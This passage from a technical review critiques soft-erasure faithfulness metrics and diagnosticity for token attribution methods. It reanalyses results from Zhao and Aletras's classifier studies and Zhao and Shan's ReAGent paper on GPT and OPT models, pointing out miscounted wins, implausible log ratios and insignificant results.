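On average x′ᵢ equals q times xᵢ, so it is a shrunken, noisy copy of the original embedding. If every attribution score is exactly 0 or 1, soft erasure becomes hard erasure with zeroed embeddings. Zhao and Aletras describe the procedure as a special case of dropout, a training technique that randomly zeroes values inside a network. Most dropout software scales up the remaining values to compensate, but the formula above does not.

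Take the text "superb acting throughout" with attribution scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and suppose each embedding has ten numbers. The average results are:

| Token | Attribution score | Numbers kept for sufficiency | Numbers kept for necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.9 | 9 | 1 |
| "acting" | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| "throughout" | 0.1 | 1 | 9 |

A second method might score the same tokens 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Hard erasure would treat the two methods alike, but the soft sufficiency test would now keep 6, 5 and 4 numbers.

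The rest of the calculation follows the hard scores. Write p(soft kept) for the model's probability of its original prediction after the sufficiency perturbation, and p(soft removed) for the same probability after the necessity perturbation. S(0) is the sufficiency of the zero baseline, as before. Then:

Soft-S = 1 − max(0, p(full) − p(soft kept))

Soft-NS = (Soft-S − S(0)) / (1 − S(0))

Soft-C = max(0, p(full) − p(soft removed))

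Soft-NC = Soft-C / (1 − S(0))

Suppose, as in the hard-erasure example, that the model's probability for this text is 0.90 on the full text and 0.50 on the zero baseline, so S(0) is 0.60. If the probability is 0.84 after the sufficiency perturbation, then Soft-S = 0.94 and Soft-NS = 0.34 / 0.40 = 0.85. If it is 0.62 after the necessity perturbation, then Soft-C = 0.28 and Soft-NC = 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70.

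The formulas imply a close relationship between the two scores. If the same perturbed text went into both, Soft-NS and Soft-NC would add up to exactly 1. The necessity test on scores a also perturbs the text just as the sufficiency test would on the reversed scores 1 − a. Therefore, averaged over the coin flips:

Soft-NC of a = 1 − Soft-NS of (1 − a)

Soft-NC measures how poorly the reversed attribution preserves the prediction. If the average Soft-NC in the example is 0.70, the reversed attribution of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would have an average Soft-NS of 0.30.

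The coin flips make each soft score partly random. A BERT embedding has 768 numbers, so a token with an attribution score of 0.5 keeps 384 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 14. The count varies little between runs, but different numbers are kept each time, which can change the model's output. The formulas use a single perturbed text, and averaging over several would reduce this noise.

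Zhao and Aletras tried two other ways to perturb the input. One added Gaussian noise to the embeddings in proportion to the attribution scores, and the other replaced the on-or-off attention mask with those scores. Both did worse in early experiments, perhaps because they were sensitive to settings such as the amount of noise, so they used only the dropout version in the full experiments.

### Datasets, models and methods

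The experiments covered short and long texts and used a different fine-tuned model for each dataset. SciBERT is a version of BERT trained on scientific papers, and RoBERTa is a version trained with a different procedure.

| Dataset | Task | Model | Average length in words | Training texts | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Positive or negative film review | BERT | 18 | 6,920 | 90.4 |
| AG News | Topic of a news article, out of four | BERT | 36 | 102,000 | 93.6 |
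| Evidence Inference | Effect of a treatment in a medical abstract, out of three | SciBERT | 363 | 5,789 | 82.3 |
| MultiRC | Whether an answer to a question about a passage is true | RoBERTa | 305 | 24,029 | 74.0 |

F1 measures how well the classifier does its task, with a maximum of 100. The five attribution methods were attention, scaled attention, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients (IG) and DeepLift. Zhao and Aletras wanted to compare the soft scores with the hard ones, and said they were not trying to find the best attribution method.

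### Diagnosticity

With no answer key for checking the new scores, Zhao and Aletras used diagnosticity, which Chan and colleagues had devised for comparing faithfulness tests. Ideally, the diagnosticity of a faithfulness score F is the probability that F prefers the more faithful of two explanations, u and v:

D(F) = P(F ranks u above v | u is more faithful than v)

In practice, u comes from a real attribution method, and v is a random attribution with scores between 0 and 1. The estimate is the share of pairs in which u gets the better score. If IG gets a better Soft-NC score than random numbers on 600 of 1,000 reviews, Soft-NC's diagnosticity on those pairs is 0.6.

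Chan and colleagues compared six hard tests in this way and found that sufficiency and necessity had the highest diagnosticity and needed few forward passes. They sampled texts and methods at random, whereas Zhao and Aletras used every combination.

### Soft scores against hard scores

The soft scores had higher average diagnosticity than their hard counterparts, and both differences were statistically significant.

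| Score | SST | Evidence Inference | AG News | MultiRC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC | 0.409 | 0.315 | 0.416 | 0.434 | 0.394 |
| Soft-NC | 0.431 | 0.628 | 0.649 | 0.406 | 0.529 |
| NS | 0.384 | 0.344 | 0.385 | 0.282 | 0.349 |
| Soft-NS | 0.467 | 0.560 | 0.294 | 0.527 | 0.462 |

Zhao and Aletras write that the soft scores won 16 of 18 comparisons, all except Soft-NC on AG News and Soft-NS on MultiRC. In their table, the exceptions are instead Soft-NC on MultiRC (0.406 against 0.434) and Soft-NS on AG News (0.294 against 0.385). The error is in both the preprint and the published version, and the detailed results in the appendix agree with the table.

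The count of 16 out of 18 also overstates how consistent the result is. The 18 comparisons are averages, by method and by dataset, of the same 40 individual results (five methods on four datasets, for necessity and for sufficiency). The soft score is higher in 28 of these, lower in 11 and equal in one. That is still a clear majority, but on MultiRC Soft-NC is lower than NC for all five methods.

Soft scores are more practical because they don't require choosing a rationale length. On SST and AG News, the diagnosticity of the hard scores rose as the rationale got longer, then fell because a long enough random rationale contains many useful words. On MultiRC, the hard scores were higher for rationales of 30% of the text than for 20%, but their diagnosticity was lower. Choosing the length with the best faithfulness score would therefore have meant using the less diagnostic test.

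Zhao and Aletras give three examples of texts where the soft scores separate real and random attributions by much wider margins than the hard scores do. For a news article about softball, IG and the random attribution had hard necessity scores of 0.186 and 0.194, but Soft-NC scores of 0.997 and 0.003. The wider margin is not clearly an improvement, because IG had scored all the tokens almost equally. Nearly equal scores can do well on both soft tests only if they are all high, because the sufficiency test then keeps almost every token and the necessity test erases almost every token. A later section discusses this problem.

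### Ties and the value of 0.5

If a real attribution were no better than random numbers, each would score higher half the time and diagnosticity would be 0.5, provided there were no ties. The Soft-NS average and both hard averages are below that. In the 40 individual results, the soft scores exceed 0.5 in 20 and the hard scores in only 3. Zhao and Aletras showed that soft scores rank real attributions above random ones more often than hard scores do, but this is a low standard given how seldom the hard scores exceed 0.5.

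Chance alone is unlikely to explain the low values. The hard scores on Evidence Inference, which has the smallest test set at 720 texts, are 0.315 and 0.344. A fair coin flipped 720 times would give a share of heads within about 0.04 of 0.5 in 95% of cases.

Ties are a better explanation. The estimate counts a pair as a win only if the real attribution scores strictly higher, as *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* makes explicit in its version of the formula. A tie therefore has the same effect as a loss. If real and random attributions win equally often and a share T of the pairs are ties, then:

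diagnosticity = (1 − T) / 2

If 7.6% of pairs tied, a method no better than random would score 0.462, the average for Soft-NS. Matching the hard averages would take more ties, 21% for NC and 30% for NS. Zhao and Aletras do not report how many pairs tied, so we can't tell whether Soft-NS was worse than random or slightly better. Counting each tie as half a win would have kept the score of a random method at 0.5.

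The formulas allow ties because of the inner clip. If neither the real nor the random attribution lowers the probability of the predicted class, both score 0 in the necessity test or 1 in the sufficiency test. This could happen often for a class that the model favours even when much of the text is missing.

Some of the losses to random rationales are real, though. In a medical abstract about the blood-pressure drug aliskiren, DeepLift's top 20% of tokens repeated "aliskiren", "from" and "in" several times. The random rationale was more varied, and removing it changed the prediction more (a hard necessity score of 0.853, against 0.813 for DeepLift). Zhao and Aletras suggest that such repetition sometimes makes random rationales more informative.

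Ties also cannot easily explain the AG News results. A method that finds the right tokens should beat random attributions on both necessity and sufficiency, but the average was 0.649 for Soft-NC and 0.294 for Soft-NS. Real attributions usually left the predicted class with a lower probability than random ones did, whether the test was supposed to remove the important tokens or keep them. MultiRC showed a weaker form of the opposite pattern. Zhao and Aletras suggest that the larger training sets of these two datasets made the models more sensitive to task-specific words, but this wouldn't explain why the two patterns are opposite. Evidence Inference is the only dataset on which both soft scores average above 0.5.

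### Are real attributions better than random ones?

Diagnosticity depends on the assumption that the real attribution in each pair is the more faithful one. Chan and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that only the real attribution is computed from the model, and they prove that if the assumption fails with probability below ε, the resulting error in diagnosticity is also below ε. But the proof doesn't show that ε is small, and it could be large for a poor attribution method. A method can compute scores from the model and still assign them to the wrong tokens, as Input×Gradient does when the output is saturated.

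Suppose a real method is more faithful than random numbers on only 70% of texts. A perfect faithfulness score would then have a diagnosticity of 0.7. A flawed score that was always higher for real attributions because of some irrelevant feature, such as larger numbers, would have a diagnosticity of 1.0 and appear better. Hard erasure uses only the ranking of the numbers, but soft erasure also uses their sizes, which makes this mistake easier to make.

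The assumption also makes some uses of the scores circular. If researchers choose a score because it rates real attributions above random ones, they can't use that result as independent evidence that the attributions are better than random. They can still use the score to compare two real methods, but diagnosticity does not measure how well it does this.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* avoids the assumption for explanations written in ordinary language. Its experiments edit a model's knowledge in two different ways that lead to the same answer. For example, asked whether Rihanna is a singer, one model should answer "no" because it was edited to treat her as a researcher, and the other because it was edited to treat her as a lawyer. The explanation that fits one model is unfaithful to the other, so the faithful explanation is known in advance and a good test should prefer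 it. In experiments on two models, all seven tests often failed to beat a random baseline. Tests with continuous scores had higher diagnosticity than tests with yes-or-no scores. This may be partly because two explanations often get the same yes-or-no score, which the formula counts as a loss. Soft-NS and Soft-NC were not among the seven tests, so these results don't carry over directly to them, but they show that a plausible test can fail when the right answer is known.

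### DeepLift's change of rank

Zhao and Aletras also reported diagnosticity separately for each attribution method and read the results as a ranking of the methods by faithfulness.

| Score | Attention | Scaled attention | Input×Gradient | IG | DeepLift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC | 0.404 | 0.405 | 0.358 | 0.428 | 0.372 |
| Soft-NC | 0.525 | 0.514 | 0.526 | 0.516 | 0.561 |
| NS | 0.400 | 0.383 | 0.300 | 0.368 | 0.294 |
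| Soft-NS | 0.479 | 0.480 | 0.444 | 0.467 | 0.441 |

DeepLift ranks first under Soft-NC but fourth out of five under NC, and it is last under both sufficiency scores. IG falls from first under NC to fourth under Soft-NC. Recommending a method from this table would therefore require deciding which score to trust. Diagnosticity can't settle that here because the same numbers are used to evaluate both the scores and the methods, so a low value could mean that either the attribution method or the faithfulness score is poor.

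DeepLift's lead under Soft-NC also depends on one dataset, SST, where it scores 0.562 and the other four methods all score close to 0.40. Averaged over the other three datasets, the five methods score between 0.554 and 0.570, and DeepLift ranks third.

Soft-NC hardly separates the methods outside SST. Their diagnosticity ranges from 0.615 to 0.638 on Evidence Inference, from 0.640 to 0.658 on AG News and from 0.397 to 0.415 on MultiRC. Zhao and Aletras took this small variation as a sign that the soft scores are robust. It may instead mean that the result depends mostly on the dataset and the classifier, and very little on which tokens a method picks. Attention and IG compute their scores in completely different ways, so it would be surprising if they were equally faithful on every long text.

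### Multilingual and monolingual classifiers

Zhao and Aletras (2024) used the soft scores on a wider range of models in a follow-up study, *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*. They asked whether attributions are equally faithful for models trained on one language and models trained on about a hundred. They covered three tasks each in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi. For each language, they fine-tuned monolingual BERT and RoBERTa models and their multilingual counterparts, mBERT and XLM-R. They used the same five attribution methods as before.

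This time they divided each faithfulness score by the score of a random attribution, so a value above 1 is better than random. The table gives the necessity results for RoBERTa and XLM-R, averaged over methods and tasks.

| Language | NC, RoBERTa | NC, XLM-R | Soft-NC, RoBERTa | Soft-NC, XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.588 | 1.210 | 1.200 | 1.195 |
| Chinese | 1.156 | 1.000 | 1.004 | 0.999 |
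| Spanish | 1.176 | 1.055 | 1.182 | 1.148 |
| French | 1.510 | 1.055 | 1.095 | 1.099 |
| Hindi | 1.097 | 1.084 | 1.012 | 0.998 |

The hard scores vary greatly between models. In French, the attributions are 51% better than random for RoBERTa and under 6% better for the multilingual XLM-R, although XLM-R is slightly more accurate at the tasks. But among the BERT models, average hard necessity is 0.100 higher for the multilingual version, so the results don't show that attributions are generally less faithful for multilingual models.

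Zhao and Aletras first considered model size. XLM-R has at least 2.2 times as many parameters as most of its monolingual counterparts, while for mBERT the ratio is about 1.5. When they replaced XLM-R with its large version, the gap in hard sufficiency grew from 0.100 to 0.186, but the gap in hard necessity fell from 0.226 to 0.197. Size alone also can't explain why mBERT, which is bigger than the monolingual BERTs, had higher scores than they did.

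They found stronger evidence for the effect of the tokenizer. XLM-R's tokenizer splits 26.1% of English words into pieces, compared with 7.6% for RoBERTa's. To test whether this matters, they replaced XLM-R's tokenizer with the French RoBERTa's, built new embeddings to match and fine-tuned the model on the French tasks.

| Model on French tasks | NC, attention | NC, IG | Soft-NC, attention | Soft-NC, IG |
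|---|---|---|---|---|
| French RoBERTa | 1.573 | 1.667 | 1.097 | 1.102 |
| XLM-R with the French tokenizer | 1.394 | 1.435 | 1.097 | 1.100 |
| XLM-R | 1.087 | 1.069 | 1.100 | 1.101 |

The new tokenizer closed about 60% of the gap in hard necessity for both methods. The swap also changed the embeddings, so it doesn't isolate the effect of splitting words, but it shows that a hard score can rise by a third with no change to the attribution method or the task. A rationale of 10% of the tokens contains fewer whole words when the tokenizer splits more words.

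Soft-NC barely changed with the swap. Zhao and Aletras conclude that monolingual and multilingual models don't differ in faithfulness when a test uses the scores of all the tokens. They suggest that the soft scores are less sensitive to tokenization because these scores don't use a fixed rationale length.

The detailed results support a less favourable reading. For English, all 60 combinations of model, task and method have a Soft-NC ratio between 1.17 and 1.22, while the hard ratios for the same combinations run from 0.92 to 3.21. Nearly all the French values are close to 1.10, most of the Spanish ones are close to 1.15, and most of the Chinese and Hindi ones are close to 1.00. The ratio seems to depend on little besides the language, which the definition of Soft-NC gives no reason to expect. A score that barely changes between attention and IG, or between 17-word reviews and 300-word passages,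 would probably also barely change between two models whose attributions differ in faithfulness. The soft sufficiency ratios vary more, from 1.04 to 1.34 in English, but they also show no significant difference between monolingual and multilingual models for any method.

The ratios also make the methods look better than diagnosticity does. On AG News with a BERT classifier, the Soft-NS ratios for the five methods range from 1.04 to 1.27. In Zhao and Aletras's 2023 experiments, which used the same dataset, pretrained BERT and five methods, the real attribution had a better Soft-NS score than a random one on only about 29% of texts. Both results can be true if the real attributions win by large margins and lose by small ones. Suppose random numbers score 0.50 on each of ten texts, and a real method scores 0.90 on three of them and 0.45 on seven. The method's average is 0.585, which gives a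 ratio of 1.17, but its diagnosticity is 0.3.

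## Eight methods compared on six GPT and OPT models

The original definitions of Soft-NS and Soft-NC require the probability of a predicted class. In *ReAGent*, Zhao and Shan adapted both scores to text generators and used them to compare eight attribution methods on six models. Their own method, ReAGent (Recursive Attribution Generator), was one of the eight and outperformed the others by a margin so large that it is hard to accept as reported.

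### From one probability to a whole distribution

The obvious adaptation is to treat every vocabulary token as a class and track the predicted token's probability, but Zhao and Shan found this probability too sensitive. It often fell almost to zero both when they kept the important tokens and when they removed them, so both differences were close to p(full). Rescaling the differences might have helped, but each input could have needed a different scale.

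They compare the model's whole next-token distribution before and after the perturbation instead. Let pᵢ be the probability of vocabulary token i given the full text, and qᵢ its probability given the perturbed text. The Hellinger distance between the two distributions is

H = (1/√2) × √[Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²]

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no possible token. Write H(kept), H(removed) and H(zero) for the distance from the full-text distribution after the sufficiency perturbation, after the necessity perturbation and on the zero baseline. The new scores are:

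Soft-NS = max(0, H(zero) − H(kept)) / H(zero)

Soft-NC = H(removed) / H(zero)

The soft erasure itself is the same as before. Here is an example with a vocabulary of three words:

| Input | "Tokyo" | "Paris" | "the" | Distance from full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Important tokens mostly kept | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.189 |
| Important tokens mostly removed | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.550 |
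| Zero baseline | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.655 |

Soft-NS is (0.655 − 0.189) / 0.655 = 0.71, and Soft-NC is 0.550 / 0.655 = 0.84.

Unlike the single-probability versions from Zhao and Aletras, the new scores depend on the whole next-token distribution. If a perturbation leaves "Tokyo" at 0.90 but moves all of the probability of "Paris" to "the", the old scores would show no change. The Hellinger distance is 0.171, nearly as large as in the second row of the table, where "Tokyo" lost 0.20. The distance also has no direction, so a perturbation that makes the model more confident in "Tokyo" counts as damage too. Most attribution methods explain the probability of the predicted token, so these scores partly test them on something they weren't designed to explain.

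Soft-NS always lies between 0 and 1. Soft-NC can exceed 1, as Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, because a perturbed text can move the output further than the zero baseline does. If the necessity perturbation in the example had made the model confident in "Paris", with probabilities of 0.02, 0.90 and 0.08, Soft-NC would have been 1.17.

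### How ReAGent scores the tokens

ReAGent needs only the generator's output probabilities, plus a second model to suggest replacement words. For this Zhao and Shan use RoBERTa, which was trained to fill gaps in text. For each predicted token, the procedure is:

1. Give every token in the prompt a random starting score.
2. Pick 30% of the tokens at random and replace them with RoBERTa's guesses.
3. Run the generator on the altered prompt and record Δp, the drop in the probability of the predicted token.
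4. Raise the scores of the replaced tokens and lower the scores of all the others, by an amount that depends on Δp.
5. Replace the 70% of tokens that now score lowest. If the predicted token is still among the generator's top three candidates, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.

In step 4, each token has a running total. The update adds ln[(1 + Δp) / (1 − Δp)] to the totals of the replaced tokens and subtracts it from the rest. Softmax then turns the totals into scores that add up to 1.

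If a prompt is reduced to "flight", "Japan" and "capital", with equal starting totals, and replacing "Japan" lowers the probability of "Tokyo" from 0.60 to 0.10, then Δp is 0.50 and the update is ln 3, or about 1.10. "Japan" then scores 0.82 and the other two score 0.09 each. If replacing "flight" next lowers the probability by only 0.02, the scores barely change. But if the loop picks "Japan" again with the same result, the score for "Japan" rises to about 0.98.

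ReAGent's scores become more extreme the longer its loop runs, because it adds up the updates without dividing by the number of steps. Soft erasure uses the sizes of the scores, so ReAGent's results depend partly on when the loop stops. The stopping rule is itself a sufficiency test, since it checks whether the top 30% of tokens can preserve the prediction.

Zhao and Shan average the scores from three runs with different random seeds. They stress that the method saves memory and computation because it needs no gradients. But the loop averaged 244 steps on the smallest GPT model. With two generator passes per step and three runs, that is nearly 1,500 forward passes to explain one token, not counting RoBERTa's. Occlusion would need 37 for a 36-token prompt.

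### Models, prompts and competing methods

The six models are GPT-2 (354 million and 1.5 billion parameters), GPT-J (6 billion), and OPT (350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion). The two smaller OPT models are Meta's releases, but the checkpoint listed for the largest is a community variant, KoboldAI's OPT-6.7B-Erebus. Differences between it and the smaller two may therefore not be due to size.

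The prompts come from three datasets. *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa, Blei and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first, Long-Range Agreement (LongRA), which uses pairs of related words such as a country and its capital. In one template, the narrator lands in Japan, mentions a bad dream in brackets, and then says he was staying in the capital. The model should continue with "Tokyo". "Japan" is the cue and the bracketed sentence is a distractor. Zhao and Shan kept only prompts for which a model predicts the same word with and without the distractor, which left 37 to 149 prompts depending on the model.

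The second dataset is a sample of 200 prompts from TellMeWhy, each a short story followed by a question about why a character did something. Lal and Mooney (2021) report that the answers to a third of their questions are not in the story, so no highlighted passage can contain them. The third dataset, WikiBio, consists of 238 openings of Wikipedia biographies, which the model continues freely. Zhao and Shan compute the soft scores for the one target word on LongRA and average them over every fifth generated token on the other two datasets.

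The seven existing methods are Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients (IG), GradientSHAP, LIME, attention averaged over all layers and heads, last-layer attention, and attention rollout. Unfortunately, the list doesn't include occlusion, the method most similar to ReAGent. Both remove tokens and measure the drop in probability, so a comparison would have shown how much ReAGent gains from replacing groups of tokens with plausible words. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) later used the same three datasets and the adapted soft scores in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, but they also didn't include plain occlusion among the existing methods they compared.

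### Results by task and by model

Each published score is the logarithm of the ratio of a method's score to that of a random attribution, so zero means no better than random and a negative value means worse. The table shows averages over the six models.

| Method | LongRA: Soft-NC | LongRA: Soft-NS | TellMeWhy: Soft-NC | TellMeWhy: Soft-NS | WikiBio: Soft-NC | WikiBio: Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
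| Attention, all layers | −0.280 | 0.099 | 2.161 | −0.300 | 1.176 | 0.302 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.048 | −0.222 | 0.070 | −0.102 | 0.092 | −0.151 |
| Attention rollout | 0.209 | −0.099 | 0.047 | −0.085 | 0.211 | −0.023 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.101 | −0.116 | 1.892 | −0.029 | 0.108 | 0.510 |
| Input×Gradient | 1.423 | 0.030 | 1.463 | −0.220 | 0.490 | −0.081 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.865 | 0.451 | 1.536 | 0.045 | 1.384 | 0.765 |
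| LIME | 0.412 | −0.012 | 0.249 | −0.091 | 1.906 | 0.461 |
| ReAGent | 5.402 | 1.136 | 4.504 | 1.024 | 1.982 | 1.087 |

ReAGent has the highest average in every column, though its Soft-NC on WikiBio is only slightly above LIME's. Among the older methods, IG has the best Soft-NS on all three datasets. It also has the best Soft-NC on LongRA, but attention has the best on TellMeWhy and LIME on WikiBio. Last-layer attention and rollout always score close to random.

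Averaging by model instead of by task shows a sharp difference between the two model families. These are the Soft-NC results for five of the methods:

| Method | GPT2-354M | GPT2-1.5B | GPT-J-6B | OPT-350M | OPT-1.3B | OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 1.142 | 1.542 | 1.387 | 0.011 | 0.865 | 1.167 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.645 | 2.449 | 1.959 | −0.051 | 0.222 | −0.022 |
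| Integrated Gradients | 2.408 | 3.442 | 2.940 | 0.323 | 0.328 | 0.129 |
| LIME | 2.269 | 3.470 | 2.086 | 0.221 | −1.431 | −1.480 |
| ReAGent | 3.202 | 5.471 | 3.916 | 2.187 | 3.753 | 5.247 |

LIME is the second-best method on GPT2-1.5B and the worst on OPT-6.7B. IG is well above random on all three GPT models but only slightly above it on the OPT models. A method's success on GPT-2 is therefore little reason to trust it on OPT. Zhao and Shan suggest that the two families work differently internally. The families might also react differently to partly zeroed embeddings, which would change the scores even if the attributions were equally good.

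The paper reports that ReAGent wins 17 of 18 comparisons, all except Soft-NS on GPT-J-6B. As in the earlier classifier study, these comparisons are overlapping averages of the same results, here 36, one for each combination of model, dataset and score. ReAGent ranks first in 23 of the 36. It wins 14 of 18 for Soft-NC but only 9 of 18 for Soft-NS, and just one of six on GPT-J-6B. Its overall record is still the best of any method, and it is the only method that beats random in all 36.

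### How large is a log ratio of 5.4?

Zhao and Shan don't state the base of the logarithm. It makes an enormous difference for the larger values:

| Published value | Times random, base 2 | Times random, natural log | Times random, base 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.451 (IG, Soft-NS, LongRA) | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 1.136 (ReAGent, Soft-NS, LongRA) | 2.2 | 3.1 | 13.7 |
| 1.865 (IG, Soft-NC, LongRA) | 3.6 | 6.5 | 73 |
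| 5.402 (ReAGent, Soft-NC, LongRA) | 42 | 222 | 252,000 |

The natural logarithm is the default in most software and seems the likeliest choice. Even so, 222 times random is an odd result.

Such a ratio requires a very small denominator. For a single text, H(zero) appears in the Soft-NC of both the method and the random scores, so it cancels, leaving H(removed) for the method divided by H(removed) for random scores. Because the Hellinger distance is at most 1, a ratio of 222 means that the random erasure moved the output by no more than 0.0045, roughly the effect of lowering the top word's probability from 0.900 to 0.896.

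Random scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 erase half of the embedding numbers on average, so they should have a much larger effect than that. The published Soft-NS results are also evidence against such small values. With evenly spread random scores, the necessity and sufficiency tests disturb the text in the same way on average, so under the formulas the average random Soft-NC and Soft-NS must add up to at least 1. For GPT2-1.5B on LongRA, ReAGent's Soft-NS is 0.492, or 1.64 times random if the log is natural. Soft-NS can't exceed 1, so the random average is at most 0.61, and the random Soft-NC must then be at least 0.39. But ReAGent's Soft-NC on the same prompts is 7.556, about 1,900 times random, so its average Soft-NC before division by the random average would have to be over 700. Soft-NC normally lies close to or below 1.

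Two explanations seem more likely. The random scores may have been rescaled to add up to 1, as ReAGent's do. On a 36-token prompt, random scores would then erase about 3% of each token and might hardly affect the output, while ReAGent could erase most of the single word "Japan". The ratio would then largely reflect how concentrated the scores are. Alternatively, the published values may be averages of the ratios for individual texts, which a few texts with near-zero random scores could dominate. Zhao and Shan don't describe how they converted each method's scores to the range from 0 to 1, so neither explanation can be confirmed from the paper. In any case, how much of the input each method erases can bias the soft scores, as a later section discusses.

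Within one model and dataset, dividing every method's average by the same random average doesn't change their order. ReAGent's first place on LongRA can therefore be valid even if the figure of 222 means very little. Comparing the sizes of these ratios across models and datasets is much less reliable, because each combination has its own random average as the denominator.

The Soft-NC values on TellMeWhy with GPT2-1.5B are a further sign that the denominator matters more than the choice of tokens. They are 4.529 for Input×Gradient, 4.443 for IG, 4.285 for attention, 4.257 for LIME and 4.186 for GradientSHAP. As on the classifiers, Soft-NC barely separates these five very different methods. Yet if the log is natural, each scores about 65 to 93 times as high as random.

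### Most Soft-NS results do not differ from random

Many scores in the full results have an asterisk. Zhao and Shan use it to mark scores that do not differ significantly from random (p > 0.05 in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test), though most readers will expect it to mark significant ones. The test ranks the differences between paired scores by size and checks whether the positive or the negative ones dominate.

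There are 144 Soft-NS results, from eight methods on six models and three datasets, and only 55 of them differ from random. ReAGent accounts for 18 of the 55, all above random. The seven older methods have 126 results between them:

- 24 are significantly better than random, 10 of them on GPT-J-6B.
- 13 are significantly worse.
- 89 show no significant difference.

About six of the 126 would pass the test by chance if no method differed from random, so the older methods have some real effects in both directions. The test may also have missed real effects in some of the 89, especially on LongRA, where one model has only 37 prompts. But these results can't support a ranking of the older methods by sufficiency. The older methods do better on Soft-NC, with a little over half of the 126 results significantly above random.

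The asterisks also change how LIME's poor Soft-NC on OPT-6.7B should be interpreted. The average of −1.48 comes almost entirely from TellMeWhy, where LIME scores −4.578. Its average on the other two datasets is about 0.07. If the log is natural, −4.578 means about one-hundredth of the random score. Yet this result has an asterisk, while LIME's score of 0.014 for OPT-1.3B on LongRA, only about 1% from random, does not. A hundredfold gap over 200 prompts can fail a rank-based test if a few extreme prompts produce the gap and the rest are split between scores above and below random. The same is true of LIME's score of −4.489 on TellMeWhy with OPT-1.3B. It is therefore more accurate to describe LIME on the larger OPT models as no different from random than as much worse.

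LIME's results still depend on the model family after this correction. On WikiBio, its Soft-NC is 3.581, 5.787 and 1.717 for the three GPT models, all significantly above random, and 0.202, 0.183 and −0.033 for the OPT models, none of them significant.

A method can also do well on necessity but poorly on sufficiency. On TellMeWhy with GPT-J-6B, averaged attention has a Soft-NC of 3.544 and a Soft-NS of −2.128, both significantly different from random. Its attributions damage the output more than random ones do, whether the test removes the important tokens or keeps them, much as the classifier attributions did on AG News.

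### Random replacement words and other settings

RoBERTa's predictions are supposed to make ReAGent more faithful by keeping the altered prompts natural. Zhao and Shan tested this by replacing tokens with random words from the vocabulary instead of these predictions.

| Model | Steps, RoBERTa | Steps, random words | Soft-NC, RoBERTa | Soft-NC, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-354M | 244 | 4,041 | 2.269 | 5.578 |
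| GPT2-1.5B | 239 | 4,379 | 5.105 | 8.173 |
| GPT-J-6B | 364 | 3,126 | 2.739 | 6.908 |
| OPT-350M | 108 | 3,776 | 3.141 | 3.947 |
| OPT-1.3B | 265 | 4,291 | 4.657 | 7.511 |
| OPT-6.7B | 259 | 4,878 | 7.486 | 9.426 |

Random words gave a higher Soft-NC than RoBERTa on all six models, and a higher Soft-NS on four. Zhao and Shan write that the alternatives to RoBERTa perform poorly and bring no consistent gain in faithfulness. That is fair for Soft-NS, and for a third option, random words of the same part of speech, which lowered Soft-NC on five of the six models, but their own table shows a consistent gain in Soft-NC for random words.

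RoBERTa clearly makes ReAGent faster, since the loop stops after a few hundred steps instead of several thousand. The extra steps may also explain the higher scores. ReAGent's totals keep growing as the loop runs, so thousands of steps will tend to concentrate nearly all of the score on a few tokens. On OPT-6.7B, the runs with random words averaged 4,878 steps, close to the paper's footnoted limit of 5,000, so most of them met ReAGent's own test for a good explanation late or not at all. They still produced the highest Soft-NC in the paper. Either unnatural replacement words lead to better attributions, which would undermine the reason for using RoBERTa, or Soft-NC rewards something other than faithfulness.

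ReAGent is also more sensitive to its settings than Zhao and Shan suggest. They tried seven combinations of replacement ratio, step limit and number of runs for GPT2-354M on LongRA. Soft-NC ranged from 1.481 to 4.009, a twelvefold difference if the log is natural. The main results for this model and dataset use the highest score, 4.009, which comes from a setting with five runs, although they say the main results use three. GradientSHAP scores 1.867 on the same prompts, higher than ReAGent under three of the seven settings. All seven settings did beat random on both scores.

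### Finding the cue and avoiding the distractor

LongRA also allows a check without soft erasure. A good rationale for "Tokyo" should contain "Japan" and none of the words about the bad dream. Vafa and colleagues devised this check to test greedy rationalization. That method starts with no tokens and repeatedly adds the token that most increases the probability of the predicted word, until the model predicts that word.

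Zhao and Shan repeated the check on GPT2-354M. For each prompt, they took as many top-scoring tokens from every method as the greedy search needed. They acknowledge that using this number favours the greedy search.

| Method | Contains the cue | Contains no distractor words |
|---|---|---|
| GradientSHAP | 1.000 | 0.592 |
| Greedy search | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.987 | 0.503 |
| Attention, all layers | 0.936 | 0.707 |
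| ReAGent | 0.930 | 0.710 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.898 | 0.745 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.471 | 0.471 |
| Attention rollout | 0.357 | 0.930 |

Each column is misleading on its own. Rollout avoids the distractor most often, but almost two-thirds of its rationales miss the cue, so at most 36% pass both tests. GradientSHAP always finds the cue but includes distractor words in about 41% of its rationales, so at least 59% pass both tests. The minimum for ReAGent, averaged attention and last-layer attention is 64%. There is no random baseline here, even though a short random rationale would often avoid the distractor too.

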